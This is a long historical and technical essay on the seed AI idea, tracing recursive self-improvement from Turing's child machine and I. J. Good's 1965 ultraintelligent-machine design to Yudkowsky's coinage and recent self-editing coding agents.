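# Seed AI: the idea of a small program that rewrites itself into a superintelligence

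## What a seed AI is

A seed AI is a program that starts out less capable than a person but understands its own code and rewrites it to become more capable. The people who proposed the idea expected each improvement to make the program better at finding further improvements, until it far exceeded human ability. Human programmers would write only the initial core, and the program would do the rest. Nobody has yet built a program that has done this. But programs that edit their own code now exist, and AI companies give a growing share of their own development work to their models, so parts of an idea that was speculative for decades can now be tested.

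### Where the term comes from

A seed AI is an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture, the overall arrangement of its parts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was drafting designs for such a machine and said he had invented the term, gave this definition in *Re: AI* (1999). He was replying to Rob Harris, who in November 1999 had dismissed the fear that a seed AI might become an enemy of humanity. Both were writing on the Extropians list, an e-mail forum for people who hoped that technology would lift the limits on human life. In Yudkowsky's account, the program redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the new intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it either reaches the limits of its hardware or becomes intelligent enough to create nanotechnology (manufacture at the scale of molecules), after which it could presumably build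 its own hardware.

Harris had met the term about eight months earlier on a philosophy list and thought it was another name for artificial life. Yudkowsky answered in *Re: seed AI* (1999) that he had published the term before then, and that others might have reinvented it with a different meaning. *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI* (1998), his announcement of a long design document, supports the first claim. It went out on 7 September 1998 and listed "The Art of Seed AIs" among the document's alternative titles.

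The 1999 definition doesn't specify how small the program is at the start. The seed AI entry on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky later founded, adds that the program would probably begin with minimal intelligence and would rewrite itself without human help. Yudkowsky, who coined the term, was more cautious in his fuller account, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002). He warned that even a primitive mind could need a great deal of complicated machinery. He also wrote that designers could not rely on a program with no intelligence becoming intelligent by rewriting itself, though he allowed that in theory it might. The popular picture of a tiny program that becomes intelligent and grows therefore goes further than he did.

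### Code, data and weights

Source code is the instructions that programmers write and read. In a chess program, the code lists the legal moves, searches through the possible replies and picks a move. The stored data are what the code reads and writes as it runs, such as the position on the board, a table of openings and a record of past games. The data change with every move, while the code stays the same.

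Weights are harder to classify as code or data. A neural network turns inputs into outputs through layers of multiplication and addition, and many of the numbers it multiplies by are its weights. A training procedure sets them, rather than a programmer, usually starting with random values and adjusting them over many rounds to reduce the network's errors. A computer stores the weights as data, in a file that contains numbers and no instructions, but they largely determine how the system behaves, as code does in an older program.

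Yudkowsky wrote about source code, but most of the ability in a current AI system is in the weights of a foundation model, a large neural network trained on broad data. The readable code is a scaffold around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. In *Hyperagents*, for instance, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let a program edit its own Python code, including the part that produces the edits, while the underlying model stayed frozen. Whether such a program rewrites "itself" depends on whether one counts the model as part of it. Yampolskiy (2015) raised a related problem in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. After enough rewrites, little of the original code survives, so it is unclear what has improved. He suggested speaking of "source-code improvement" instead of "self-improvement".

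### Ordinary learning and recursive self-improvement

Suppose that a chess program scores a position with the formula

S = 9Q + 5R + 3B + 3N + P,

where each letter stands for the program's own count of queens, rooks, bishops, knights or pawns, less its opponent's. A simple learning program plays ten thousand games against itself and after each one nudges the multipliers towards values that would have predicted the result better. The value of a knight might drift from 3 to 3.2. The program plays better chess, but the rule for nudging is the same after the last game as after the first, and once the multipliers settle there is little left for it to learn.

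Now suppose a program can edit its search. With about 35 legal moves at each turn, looking four moves ahead (two for each side) means scoring 35⁴ positions, or about 1.5 million. The program might work out that once a single reply refutes a move, it can skip the other replies, and rewrite its search accordingly. Programmers call this alpha-beta pruning. If the program also tries the best moves first, the count falls to 35² + 35² − 1, or 2,449, a saving that tuning the multipliers could not have produced.

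In recursive self-improvement, each gain makes the system better at producing the next one. The chess program does not yet do this, because it has become better at chess but not at programming, and its next edit will be no easier than the last. Its edits would have to improve its ability to edit itself. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to write better poetry, which does not necessarily make it better at modifying its own code. For a coding agent, the task and the means of improvement are largely the same, which is why most recent work on self-rewriting programs has focused on coding.

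Yudkowsky distinguished weak from strong self-improvement by dividing the process into an improver and the content it works on. In a weakly self-improving process, the improver stays roughly constant. For example, human culture grew exponentially because knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire, but human brains hardly changed. In a strongly self-improving process, improving the content also improves the improver. The programs that learned chess and Go by self-play in the 2010s were weakly self-improving, because they used a fixed learning algorithm designed by human engineers. They still reached superhuman play, so a system can surpass people in a narrow field without recursive self-improvement.

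The line between the two categories is somewhat blurred. A person learns how to learn, but the low-level machinery in the brain that supports this does not change. Yudkowsky classed this case as weak in *Re: Seed AI milestones* (2002), while discussing it with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) arranges current systems by degree: some use a fixed loop to evolve their products, some modify the agent itself, and a few modify the process that generates later modifications.

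An early reader, Emlyn O'Regan, thought the idea was circular. He held that if a program optimises its code in order to get better at optimising its code, the standard for "better" has to lie outside the code. Yudkowsky answered in *Re: Seed AI* (1999) that optimising code consists of many smaller skills, such as analysing causes and combining designs, and that the program can measure its success at each of them on particular subproblems. He pointed to EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat whose rules of thumb worked on one another as well as on outside problems. I think this answers the charge of circularity, but it leaves open whether getting better at the smaller skills makes the program better at optimising code overall. Wen (2026) argues in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that this needs evidence, because repeated optimisation alone does not establish recursive improvement. A researcher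 must also show that the procedure for making updates has improved.

### Good's argument and Minsky's remark

The reasoning behind seed AI is older than the term. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines, and these could design better ones still. Good concluded that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

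Good's definition guarantees that the machine designs better than people do, but this is not enough to guarantee an explosion. If the machine was the best that people could make, a better designer could plausibly improve on it. But an explosion also requires that the gains do not shrink too quickly from one generation to the next. If each generation gained half as much as the one before, the total would never exceed twice the first gain, since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … approaches 2. Good's argument does not rule this out.

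Good's argument does not describe a seed AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) interprets Good as describing a feedback process in technology, which need not involve a single program rewriting its own code. Good's machine also starts far above human ability, while a seed AI starts below it, so his argument covers at most the last part of a seed AI's path to superintelligence.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research in the United States, came closer to the later idea. In a passage from September 1966, which Scientific American reprinted as *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*, he wrote that a program could improve itself substantially only if it had at least a rudimentary understanding of how it solved problems and some ability to recognise an improvement. With a model of its own workings, it could apply its problem-solving to itself. Programs at the time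 could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. Minsky expected "a rapid evolutionary process" to begin once people had devised programs with a genuine capacity for self-improvement.

Neither argument limits the size of the first machine. Good set a threshold of ability and Minsky a threshold of self-understanding, and a machine that met either might take up a few pages of code or fill a building. Good expected the first one to need vast artificial neural circuitry. The mathematician John von Neumann wrote of a "critical size", below which machines could build only poorer machines and above which they could build ever more complex ones, but the passage Yampolskiy quotes includes no figure for it.

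### Five claims in one idea

The idea of a seed AI joins five claims:

1. The program begins small, with a core that is short and less able than a person.
2. It can read itself. It has self-legibility, the ability to read its own workings and predict what a change to them would do.
3. It can change itself soundly, so that the new version really is better and still does what the old one was for.
4. Its gains compound.
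5. A few people could build it.

Each of these can be true while the others are false. Turing's child machine, a simple program that teachers would educate to adult ability, starts small and never needs to read its own code. A huge system might read its own code perfectly and find nothing worth changing. A compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, can soundly optimise its own code, but the gains run out. Yampolskiy imagines a speed-up of perhaps 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second and soon none. Gains might compound across an industry of people, AI agents and data centres even if no program in it rewrites itself. And a small team might discover how to build a very capable machine that never changes its own code.

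People usually infer the fifth claim, that a handful of programmers should be enough, from the first and the fourth, that the start is small and the machine does the rest. Yudkowsky did not always draw that inference. When he was asked in June 1999 whether he had begun to build his AI, he replied in *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept* (1999) that he needed massive hardware, open-source volunteers able to write a new kind of software, and the will of the computing community to do it.

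Current discussions of recursive self-improvement retain the fourth claim but drop most of the others. The AI company Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (2026), uses the phrase for an AI system that fully autonomously designs and develops its own successor, and adds that this has not happened yet. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "self" in a purely structural sense, meaning that the process refers back to itself, wherever the machine's boundaries lie. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects that the boundaries matter because something has to supply the signal that distinguishes good changes from bad ones, and a model that does well where a computer can check the answer may do badly where it cannot. Evidence that AI speeds up AI research bears on compounding, but not on whether a short program could start the process or whether a few people could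 write one.

### A short chronology

- 1948: Turing writes *Intelligent Machinery*, a report on machines that training would organise.
- 1950: Turing proposes the child machine.
- 1951: Turing predicts that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", in a lecture that Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, includes in a timeline of early ideas.
- 1959: Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, foresees an "explosion" once a machine is good enough to design a better one.
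- 1965–1966: Good publishes the fuller argument, and Minsky's remark follows.
- 1987: The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber moves from informal talk to concrete algorithms for recursive self-improvement, as *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) tells the history.
- 1998: Yudkowsky announces *Coding a Transhuman AI*.
- 2000: The Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky will work on seed AI, comes into being in July.
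- 2002: Yudkowsky gives his fullest account, in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*.
- 2003: Schmidhuber describes the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful.
- 2024: The Self-Taught Optimizer, a program that improves other programs, takes itself as input. According to *Dalek* (2026), its average performance rises when it runs on the model GPT-4 and falls on weaker models.
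- 2025: The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent, edits its own code and relies on tests in place of proofs.
- 2026: *Hyperagents* opens the editing procedure itself to change. Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May. In September Wen finds that systems can keep useful changes and sometimes improve how they make them, but that no study has yet established reliably accelerating self-improvement.

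## Turing's child machine

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the child machine as a way to avoid writing an intelligent program by hand. In 1936 he had described a universal machine, which can carry out any computation once it has the right program. The child machine appears in the last section of "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950). Earlier in that paper he introduced the imitation game, now usually called the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing expected machines to play this game well by the end of the century. He admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for this, and used the last section to describe how people might build such a machine.

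### The cost of writing an adult mind

Turing cited estimates of the brain's storage capacity that ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits, or bits. He favored the lower estimates and believed that the higher kinds of thinking used only a very small fraction of that capacity. He wrote that he would be surprised if playing the imitation game required more than 10⁹ bits, at least against a blind opponent. That is about 125 megabytes, half of what he gave as the capacity of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Electronic parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, so he expected the main difficulty to be programming the machine rather than building the hardware.

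Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, he reckoned, about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". The sum comes to

60 workers × 50 years × 365 days × 1,000 digits ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ digits,

or about 0.9 × 10⁹ if they worked 300 days a year. Either figure roughly matches his storage estimate, so he was evidently pricing a machine whose every digit people had written, its knowledge of the world included. Programmers throw away and correct much of what they write, so the real cost would have been higher than 3,000 worker-years.

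Turing's estimate of sixty workers was for the method he wanted to avoid. He did not say how long the child program would be or how many people would write it, so his figure is not comparable with post-2000 estimates of team size for seed AI.

### A small program and a long education

In Turing's account, an adult mind comes from its initial state at birth, its education, and its other experience. He proposed to program only the initial state. He supposed that a child's brain is something like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped that there was so little mechanism that something like it would be easy to program. As a first approximation, he assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child. If one teacher worked full-time for twenty years, the education would take 20 worker-years instead of 3,000.

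Today's foundation models support one part of this hope better than the other. The programs that train them are short compared with the weights they produce, but training uses far more text than any child hears or reads.

Turing did not expect the first child machine to be good. An experimenter would have to teach one, see how well it learned, then try another. He compared this to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to the structure as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. He expected the process to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a mutation that will cure it. But every failed candidate takes some teaching. In the example above, teaching 150 candidates in full would cancel the whole saving, so the method depends on spotting bad candidates early.

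Proudfoot (2017), in *Child machines*, quotes a biological argument from Turing's earlier work for expecting the initial state to be small. Turing thought of an infant's cortex as a largely random network that training organises, and producing such a network would not take a very complex system of genes. This is a reasonable argument for a short program, but a short program can be very hard to find. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to find intelligence by simulating the evolution of nervous systems. To finish within a year, a computer would have to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second, while the fastest supercomputer of September 2013 managed 3.39 × 10¹⁶. Designers who aim at intelligence could avoid much of evolution's waste, as Turing expected. But Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce the computation by five powers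 of ten or twenty-five, so the computing power needed for Turing's search remains almost entirely unknown.

### Reward, punishment and language

The simplest way to teach the machine is with punishments, which make it less likely to repeat what it just did, and rewards, which make it more likely to. Turing noted that these definitions do not assume the machine has feelings.

Rewards and punishments carry very little information. Turing pointed out that if a teacher has no other means of communication, the pupil cannot receive more information than the number of rewards and punishments. He imagined a child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by playing Twenty Questions, with a blow for every "no". For a text of 1,000 letters from a 26-letter alphabet, the child would need up to 4,700 yes-or-no answers. Filling a store of 10⁹ digits at one signal a second, day and night, would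 take about 32 years.

Turing wrote that the machine also needs "unemotional" channels, through which the teacher can give orders in a language, perhaps a symbolic one. The teacher could use rewards and punishments to train the machine to obey these orders, and would need them much less often after that. In Turing's example, the machine has a built-in system of logic. The teacher says "Do your homework now," and the machine records as a fact that the teacher said this. It already holds as a fact that everything the teacher says is true, and from the two it derives the command itself. The machine is built to carry out any command that becomes well established, so it starts its homework.

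Turing wrote that opinions might vary about how complex the child machine should be. One could make it as simple as possible or build in a complete system of logic, in which case definitions and propositions would take up most of its memory. He did not choose between them. He hoped that children's brains start with a small core, but he was prepared to try a larger one in the machine.

Turing also thought it wise to include a random element. He treated learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher, and he compared two ways of searching with a puzzle: find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can try 51, 52 and so on, or pick numbers at random. The systematic method is faster here, since it reaches 81, the only answer, on the 31st try, while random picking takes about 150 tries on average. But a systematic search may have to cross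 an enormous region without solutions before it reaches the first one. Turing expected many different behaviours to satisfy a teacher, so random picking seemed to him the better method for learning.

### The teachable networks of 1948

Turing had been thinking about child machines for years. Donald Michie recalled that he, Turing and I. J. Good had a sort of discussion club about the idea while they worked at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. Good later planned to teach his own, far larger machine like a child. After the war Turing designed a computer, the Automatic Computing Engine, for the National Physical Laboratory near London, and then took a year away to study whether a machine could learn from experience. The laboratory's director, Sir Charles Darwin, called the resulting report, "Intelligent Machinery" (1948), a "schoolboy's essay", and Turing never published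 it.

Much of the report concerns what he called unorganised machines, which somebody puts together largely at random from standard parts and then trains. The simplest, the A-type, is a network of identical units that all act together at the ticks of a clock. Each unit takes its two inputs from units chosen at random. Its state at the next tick is

new state = 1 − (first input × second input),

where every state is 0 or 1. A unit therefore switches to 0 only when both its inputs were 1. Trivial as the rule looks, a suitable arrangement of such units can perform any operation of elementary logic. Turing described the A-type as about the simplest model of a nervous system with randomly arranged neurons.

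Turing's B-type network can be trained because every connection has a small switching device that a teacher can set. In one setting the device passes the signal on with 0 and 1 exchanged, and in the other it sends out a constant 1, which in effect cuts the connection. The teacher organises the network by choosing which connections work. Copeland and Proudfoot (1996), in *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism*, argue that Turing was probably the first person to consider building computing machines from randomly connected, neuron-like elements. They also found that he was wrong to claim that a large enough B-type could do any required job, because networks that fit his definition cannot compute some logical functions. Putting two devices in a row on each connection would fix this.

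More seriously, Turing had no procedure for working out which connections to switch. He also had almost nothing to run a network on. In July 1948 the only electronic stored-program computer, the Manchester machine, held 1,100 binary digits. Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark ran the first computer simulation of a small neural network in 1954, the year Turing died.

He did train a machine of another kind, the P-type, by hand. It uses a table rather than a network. For each of the machine's states, the table lists an action and a digit, 0 or 1, that determines the next state, but many of the digits are missing at first. In an example that Copeland and Proudfoot work through, the machine has five states and the entry for state 4 is blank. When it reaches state 4, the machine picks a digit at random and enters it tentatively; a 0 will lead to state 3 and a 1 back to state 4. A "pleasure" signal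 makes all the tentative entries permanent. A "pain" signal erases them all, so a good choice can be lost along with a bad one.

Working with paper and pencil, Turing added an external memory to a P-type machine and trained it into a universal machine. Proudfoot reports that he was dissatisfied because the machine learned so slowly that it needed a great deal of teaching, and because the added memory meant that it had hardly been unorganised to begin with. He was referring to this experiment in 1950 when he wrote that he had taught one child machine "a few things", but by a method too unorthodox to count as a real success. At that point, there was very little evidence that a teacher could educate a simple program to adult ability.

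### How a machine's rules can change

Turing recognised that the idea of a learning machine might look paradoxical. A machine's rules are supposed to describe completely how it will react, whatever happens to it. They should therefore already cover everything it will do after it has learned, so it is hard to see how learning could change them.

Turing agreed that the complete rules never change, but said the rules that learning alters are "of a rather less pretentious kind" and hold only for a time. He suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States, under which legislators pass and repeal ordinary laws while the procedure for making them stays the same. In the P-type, the entries in the table are like ordinary laws. The rule that pain erases tentative entries is part of the constitution, so teaching cannot change it.

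In his 1948 report, Turing wrote that talk of a machine modifying itself is "really a nonsensical form of phraseology", though convenient, because he defined a machine as the fixed relation between each of its possible configurations and the next. The phrase becomes useful only after someone has divided the machine's operations into normal and self-modifying ones. For a computer, he thought it natural to say that it modifies itself when its own operations alter the part of the store that holds its programs. The same point applies to a seed AI, since a program that rewrites every line of its code still runs on a processor whose rules it has not changed.

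### Teaching compared with self-rewriting

The child machine and the seed AI both start from a core that people write, and most of their final ability comes later. A child machine gets it from a teacher. Turing wanted a highly competent schoolmaster who was forbidden any detailed knowledge of the machine's inner workings. He expected teachers to remain very largely ignorant of what went on inside, even when they could partly predict the pupil's behaviour. The method therefore does not depend on self-legibility, because neither the teacher nor the machine has to understand the program. The teacher judges and corrects behaviour without proof that a change is sound. Turing accepted that learned processes never give completely certain results, since otherwise the machine could not unlearn them.

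Teaching the machine takes up the teacher's time, but Turing saw a way to reduce this. In his 1948 report, he suggested programming "teaching policies" into the computer along with the pupil, letting the whole system run, and then checking its progress as an "inspector of schools" would. People would still have to devise the policies and decide what counted as progress.

Bostrom treats the seed AI as a variation on Turing's child machine. He reads Turing's machine as having a relatively fixed architecture and developing by accumulating content, whereas a seed AI can improve its own architecture. At first it might do this by trial and error, by acquiring information or with help from its programmers. Later it would understand its own workings well enough to design new algorithms.

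Some early programs fit Bostrom's description of the child machine. In 1951 Anthony Oettinger, at Cambridge, ran a program that simulated a small child on a shopping trip. According to Proudfoot, it learned which shops stocked which goods, so that it could later go straight to the right one. The program gained content, a list of where to find things.

In a 1947 lecture in London, Turing imagined a computer whose initial programs could modify themselves if good reason arose. After a while the instructions might have changed "out of all recognition", and the machine might be getting the results its builders wanted much more efficiently. He compared it to a pupil who had learned much from his master but added much more by his own work. His 1950 paper also describes propositions that tell a machine with built-in logic which rule to apply next, such as not to use a slower method when another has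 proved quicker. Turing wrote that good choices of this kind separate a brilliant reasoner from a "footling" one. He thought the machine might produce some of these propositions itself, which would change how it thinks as well as what it knows.

In Turing's 1950 scheme, the experimenter traces a weakness to its cause and chooses the next mutation, whereas a seed AI would do this for itself. Turing did not describe a machine that studies its own design in order to produce a better one. He came closest when he suggested that, late in its education, a machine's memory might include parts of its own configuration, so that it would begin to remember what its thoughts had been. Bostrom's contrast between the child machine and the seed AI is right about who does the redesigning, but wrong if it means that a child machine's program must stay as its programmers wrote it.

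Turing was unsure whether the gains would compound. His 1950 paper compares a mind to an atomic pile, an early nuclear reactor. A neutron entering the pile from outside causes a disturbance that dies away if the pile is below a critical size and grows if it is larger. He thought most human minds are subcritical, meaning that an idea put to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. If each idea prompts 0.8 further ideas on average, the chain totals 1/(1 − 0.8), or five ideas in all, while at an average above one it can grow without limit. He asked whether a machine could be supercritical and did not claim to have shown that it could. Proudfoot also quotes his hope for "a sort of snowball effect", in which everything the machine had learned made the next thing easier to learn.

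Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, reports that attempts to build a system that learns and improves itself indefinitely had failed consistently for half a century, and that the belief in such a system had become known as the "bootstrap fallacy". Turing had asked for patience in the 1947 lecture, arguing that no person adds very much to the body of knowledge and that we should not expect more of a machine. He did not think a machine would build up a great many programs on its own, and he wanted it to stay in contact with people so that it could adapt to their standards.

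## The machine I. J. Good described in 1965

Good kept Turing's plan of educating a machine like a child, but he wanted the machine to be a vast network of artificial neurons, and he expected its price to be "exceedingly high". He spent most of his 1965 paper on how such a network could remember words and their meanings. The famous lines on the intelligence explosion fill less than a page. Good based the paper on talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, and published it in volume 6 of *Advances in Computers*. He offered no blueprint and hardly mentioned electronic hardware, but he gave enough detail to show what sort of machine he expected to come first.

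### The perceptron and random wiring

Good had sketched an earlier version in a lecture at IBM in December 1958, which the company printed the following June. His main subject was the perceptron, a trainable network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had proposed. A grid of sensory points feeds a set of association units through random connections, some excitatory and some inhibitory. In the simplest version, a unit that receives excitation from x active points and inhibition from y has the output

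(x − y)v,

where v is the unit's current value. The experimenter decides which responses send back reinforcement, and reinforcement raises v. Rosenblatt hoped that such a machine would form concepts like "square" and "circle" without a programmer having to define them.

Good found the evidence thin. Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems, and nobody had properly reported the experiments. A perceptron was rumoured to be able to tell squares from circles, but Good pointed out that each new square might simply have covered much the same area as one of the many squares the machine had already seen.

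Good liked the random wiring. He argued that a large enough random network contains every network that anyone will ever need, and that randomness might solve some design problems "by simply evading them". He guessed that efficient thinking machines would eventually join a general-purpose computer to partly random networks. The computer would do the kinds of thinking that people had completely analysed, and the networks would do the rest. He thought this division would roughly match the one between the conscious and the unconscious mind.

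### The parts of the machine

The 1965 machine follows the same plan on a much larger scale. Good put the human cerebral cortex at about five billion neurons, each with thousands of connections, and expected computers to pulse perhaps a million times faster than the brain. Even if each neuron needed only one pulse, a computer that handled them one at a time would run 5,000 times slower than the cortex. Good therefore thought the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with a very large number of components working at once. He wasn't certain, because reliable components might need far fewer operations than neurons do.

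Because a network of this size is hard to wire, Good suggested giving many of the components a tiny radio transmitter and receiver with a range much shorter than the machine. One artificial neuron would reach a neighbour by transmitting on or near the neighbour's receiving frequency, and a closer match would make the connection stronger. The network could then learn by retuning its receivers.

An ordinary computer would work alongside the network and handle the more formal operations. The machine would also have a multimillion-dollar information-retrieval installation, with a large capacity but relatively slow. Good remarked that these two additions would add little to the total cost. He also wanted the machine to be something of a robot, with sight, touch and artificial limbs, because a human teacher would find it easier to instruct a machine whose activity was concrete. This design is closer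 in outline to a present-day foundation model with tools and a searchable store attached than to a program that edits its own source code.

Good favored the network for its recall as well as its speed. He estimated that nobody can learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime. Machines could already store that many, but finding the right one quickly was the hard part. A vocabulary of 30,000 words has about 450 million pairs, and a conventional computer would have to keep long lists of associated words and compare them at every step. If each word had its own neuron, the connections would be very expensive and most of the machine would be idle at any moment.

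He also argued that the machine should store meanings instead of wordings, because this requires fewer associations. If people can express each proposition in 100 ways, the machine would need 10,000 associations (100 × 100) to link two propositions through their wordings, but only one to link their meanings. Good admitted that 100 was a pure guess.

### Assemblies and subassemblies

Good adapted his account of memory from the psychologist Donald Hebb. In Hebb's theory, a word or familiar idea corresponds to a cell assembly, a large group of neurons that excite one another and stay active together for about half a second. An active assembly suppresses the rest of the cortex enough to prevent any other assembly from becoming active. Each neuron belongs to many assemblies, so losing a single neuron does little harm.

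To estimate the size of an assembly, Good borrowed a method for coding library cards, in which a clerk represents each index term by punching a set of randomly chosen holes. The method works best when a card carrying all its terms has half its positions punched. If a fraction f of the positions represents one term and a card carries 20 terms, then

(1 − f)²⁰ = ½,

which gives f ≈ 0.034, or about a thirtieth. Good chose 20 because Twenty Questions is a reasonably fair game. He concluded that a word might occupy a thirtieth of the neurons in the cortex, and called this not much better than a guess.

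Good's main modification was the subassembly, a smaller and more densely connected group of neurons, which he used to explain how one thought leads to the next. When an assembly tires and breaks up, some of its subassemblies stay active, typically for about ten seconds. The next assembly to fire depends on current sensory input, the assembly that was just active, and the subassemblies still active from earlier assemblies. Two ideas are associated largely because their assemblies share subassemblies.

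Good illustrated this with people who can recite several hundred digits of pi, such as the mathematician A. C. Aitken. Suppose the reciter has one assembly for each of the ten digits. The latest digit alone cannot determine the next, since in 3.14159 the digit 1 is followed first by 4 and then by 5. But if no run of six digits occurs twice in the first 500, any six in a row determine the next. For example, 5 follows the run 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6.

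The reciter's brain therefore has to keep track of the last six digits and their order. Suppose that each digit leaves six subassemblies behind and that one of them dies out at every beat. Just before the reciter says 5, the 6 just spoken still has all six, the 2 before it has five, and so on back to the 4, which has one. The same digits in a different order would leave a different pattern, so the pattern can select the next assembly. Good drew the testable conclusion that a reciter who slows down too much should lose their place, and that the slowest workable pace would show how long subassemblies last.

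The simple version has a weakness that Good did not discuss. If a digit occurs twice among the six digits, its second firing restarts its subassemblies and hides the trace of the first. His example has no repeated digit, but about 85% of six-digit strings have one. The surviving traces would still narrow the possibilities, and Good thought that a prodigy like Aitken might well have separate assemblies for pairs of digits, which would preserve more of the order.

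Hebb's original theory had a more serious problem. His student P. M. Milner pointed out that if neurons only excited one another, an active assembly would spread until it filled the cortex, leaving room for only one assembly. Good proposed a central control that sends out more inhibition as activity rises, an idea he took from the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield's work on a controlling region deep in the brain. Good's artificial network would therefore be shaped like an umbrella, with a thin sheet for the cortex and connections running down to a central point.

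Good also had to explain how the network would form general ideas. People can see that "ferry" goes with "fare" even if they have never met the two words together, because they know that "bus" goes with "fare". He supposed that an active assembly slightly activates all the assemblies closely associated with it, and that a group often activated together gradually acquires an assembly of its own, perhaps for the word "vehicle". He called making sure that this mechanism worked one of the most vital problems of the design, and he did not solve it.

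### The learning rule and the teacher

A network of this kind learns by changing the strengths of its connections. In Good's rule, each connection has a small number of possible strengths. A connection that goes unused for a certain time has a small chance of dropping one step, and one that helps activate or inhibit a neuron has a small chance of rising one step. Strong connections are more likely than weak ones to drop when idle and less likely to rise when used, so the connections don't all end up at maximum strength.

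Good kept the chances small because every connection serves many memories. If every use changed every connection involved, each new thought would disturb the old ones too quickly for the machine to be useful. If an assembly uses a million connections and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of rising in strength, each use strengthens about a thousand of them, which may be enough to leave a trace. Any particular connection, however, is strengthened only once in a thousand uses on average. In Good's theory, the downward steps account for forgetting and also explain why an often-recalled memory becomes vivid but loses detail, since its weaker subassemblies gradually drop away.

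The teacher would train the machine by positive and negative reinforcement, as in Turing's scheme. Good described how a child might learn to speak this way. The brain's pleasure centres respond when the child makes a sound that matches one it recently heard, and parents reward new sounds with attention. Assemblies form first for the simplest sounds, then for syllables and short words. Later, words become linked to the objects and activities that accompany them.

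Good did not work out how the teacher's reward would favour the connections that led to a good answer. Under his rule, a connection was used successfully if it helped to activate or inhibit a neuron, whether or not the teacher liked the result. Today's training procedures calculate which direction of change in each weight would reduce the error. His rule has no such calculation, so there is little reason to think that the network would have learned language as he hoped.

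Good thought the hardest part would be enabling a machine to learn its early lessons. He found a baby's ability to become familiar with objects and sounds more remarkable than anything later in its intellectual development. If so, he wrote, most of the struggle would be to build a machine with the intelligence of an ape. He thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human intelligence, they could make it ultraintelligent at double the cost, though he did not explain that figure.

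### What it would cost

Good priced an artificial neuron at ten dollars. At that price, a hundred billion dollars would buy

$100,000,000,000 ÷ $10 = 10¹⁰ neurons,

which was his 1958 figure for the whole brain. He wrote that the money might be enough to simulate "a whole man", but in the lecture he had put the entire nervous system at about 10¹¹ neurons, which would cost ten times as much.

The economist C. F. Carter had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. Good called this sum a keynes and used it to measure the benefits of an ultraintelligent machine. Such a machine would by definition be worth far more than one keynes, and because it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, he thought that a million keynes, or a megakeynes, might not be extravagant. He thought sponsors were unlikely to pay more than a thousandth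 of a keynes, and even that might be hard to raise "without first building the machine!"

A millikeynes was 100 million pounds, or about $280 million at the time. That would have bought 28 million artificial neurons, less than 0.3% of a brain. It was still a huge sum for this kind of research. In his lecture, Good had listed a $100,000 grant among the results of Rosenblatt's publicity, and a millikeynes was 2,800 times as much.

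Good also stated how likely success would have to be for a millikeynes to be worth spending, but the online transcription of his paper has garbled the number. It reads "108", followed by a transcriber's reminder to check the superscript. A probability cannot exceed one, so the exponent was presumably negative, and 10⁻⁸ is a plausible reading but not a confirmed one. His other figures give a break-even chance of

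10⁻³ keynes ÷ 10⁶ keynes = 10⁻⁹,

or one in a billion. At 10⁻⁸, the expected benefit would be ten times the cost.

This calculation assumes that the machine would be beneficial, but Good himself wrote that he was uncertain whether its value would be positive or negative, since it might make the human race redundant. If a working machine has a 60% chance of being worth a megakeynes and a 40% chance of doing equal harm, its expected value falls to a fifth of a megakeynes, and the break-even chance of success rises to one in 200 million. If the harm is more likely than the benefit, building the machine isn't worth the expense, however likely it is to work.

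### Money in place of ingenuity

Good thought that builders could make up for a poor design by using more components. He wrote that a well-designed machine of 10⁹ components might be "educable to ultra-intelligence", and that a much more careless one of 10¹³, ten thousand times as many, might be equally good. He gave both numbers as examples, without deriving them. The idea behind them came partly from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, who believed that a very wide class of machines might behave intelligently if they had enough internal connections and enough possible states.

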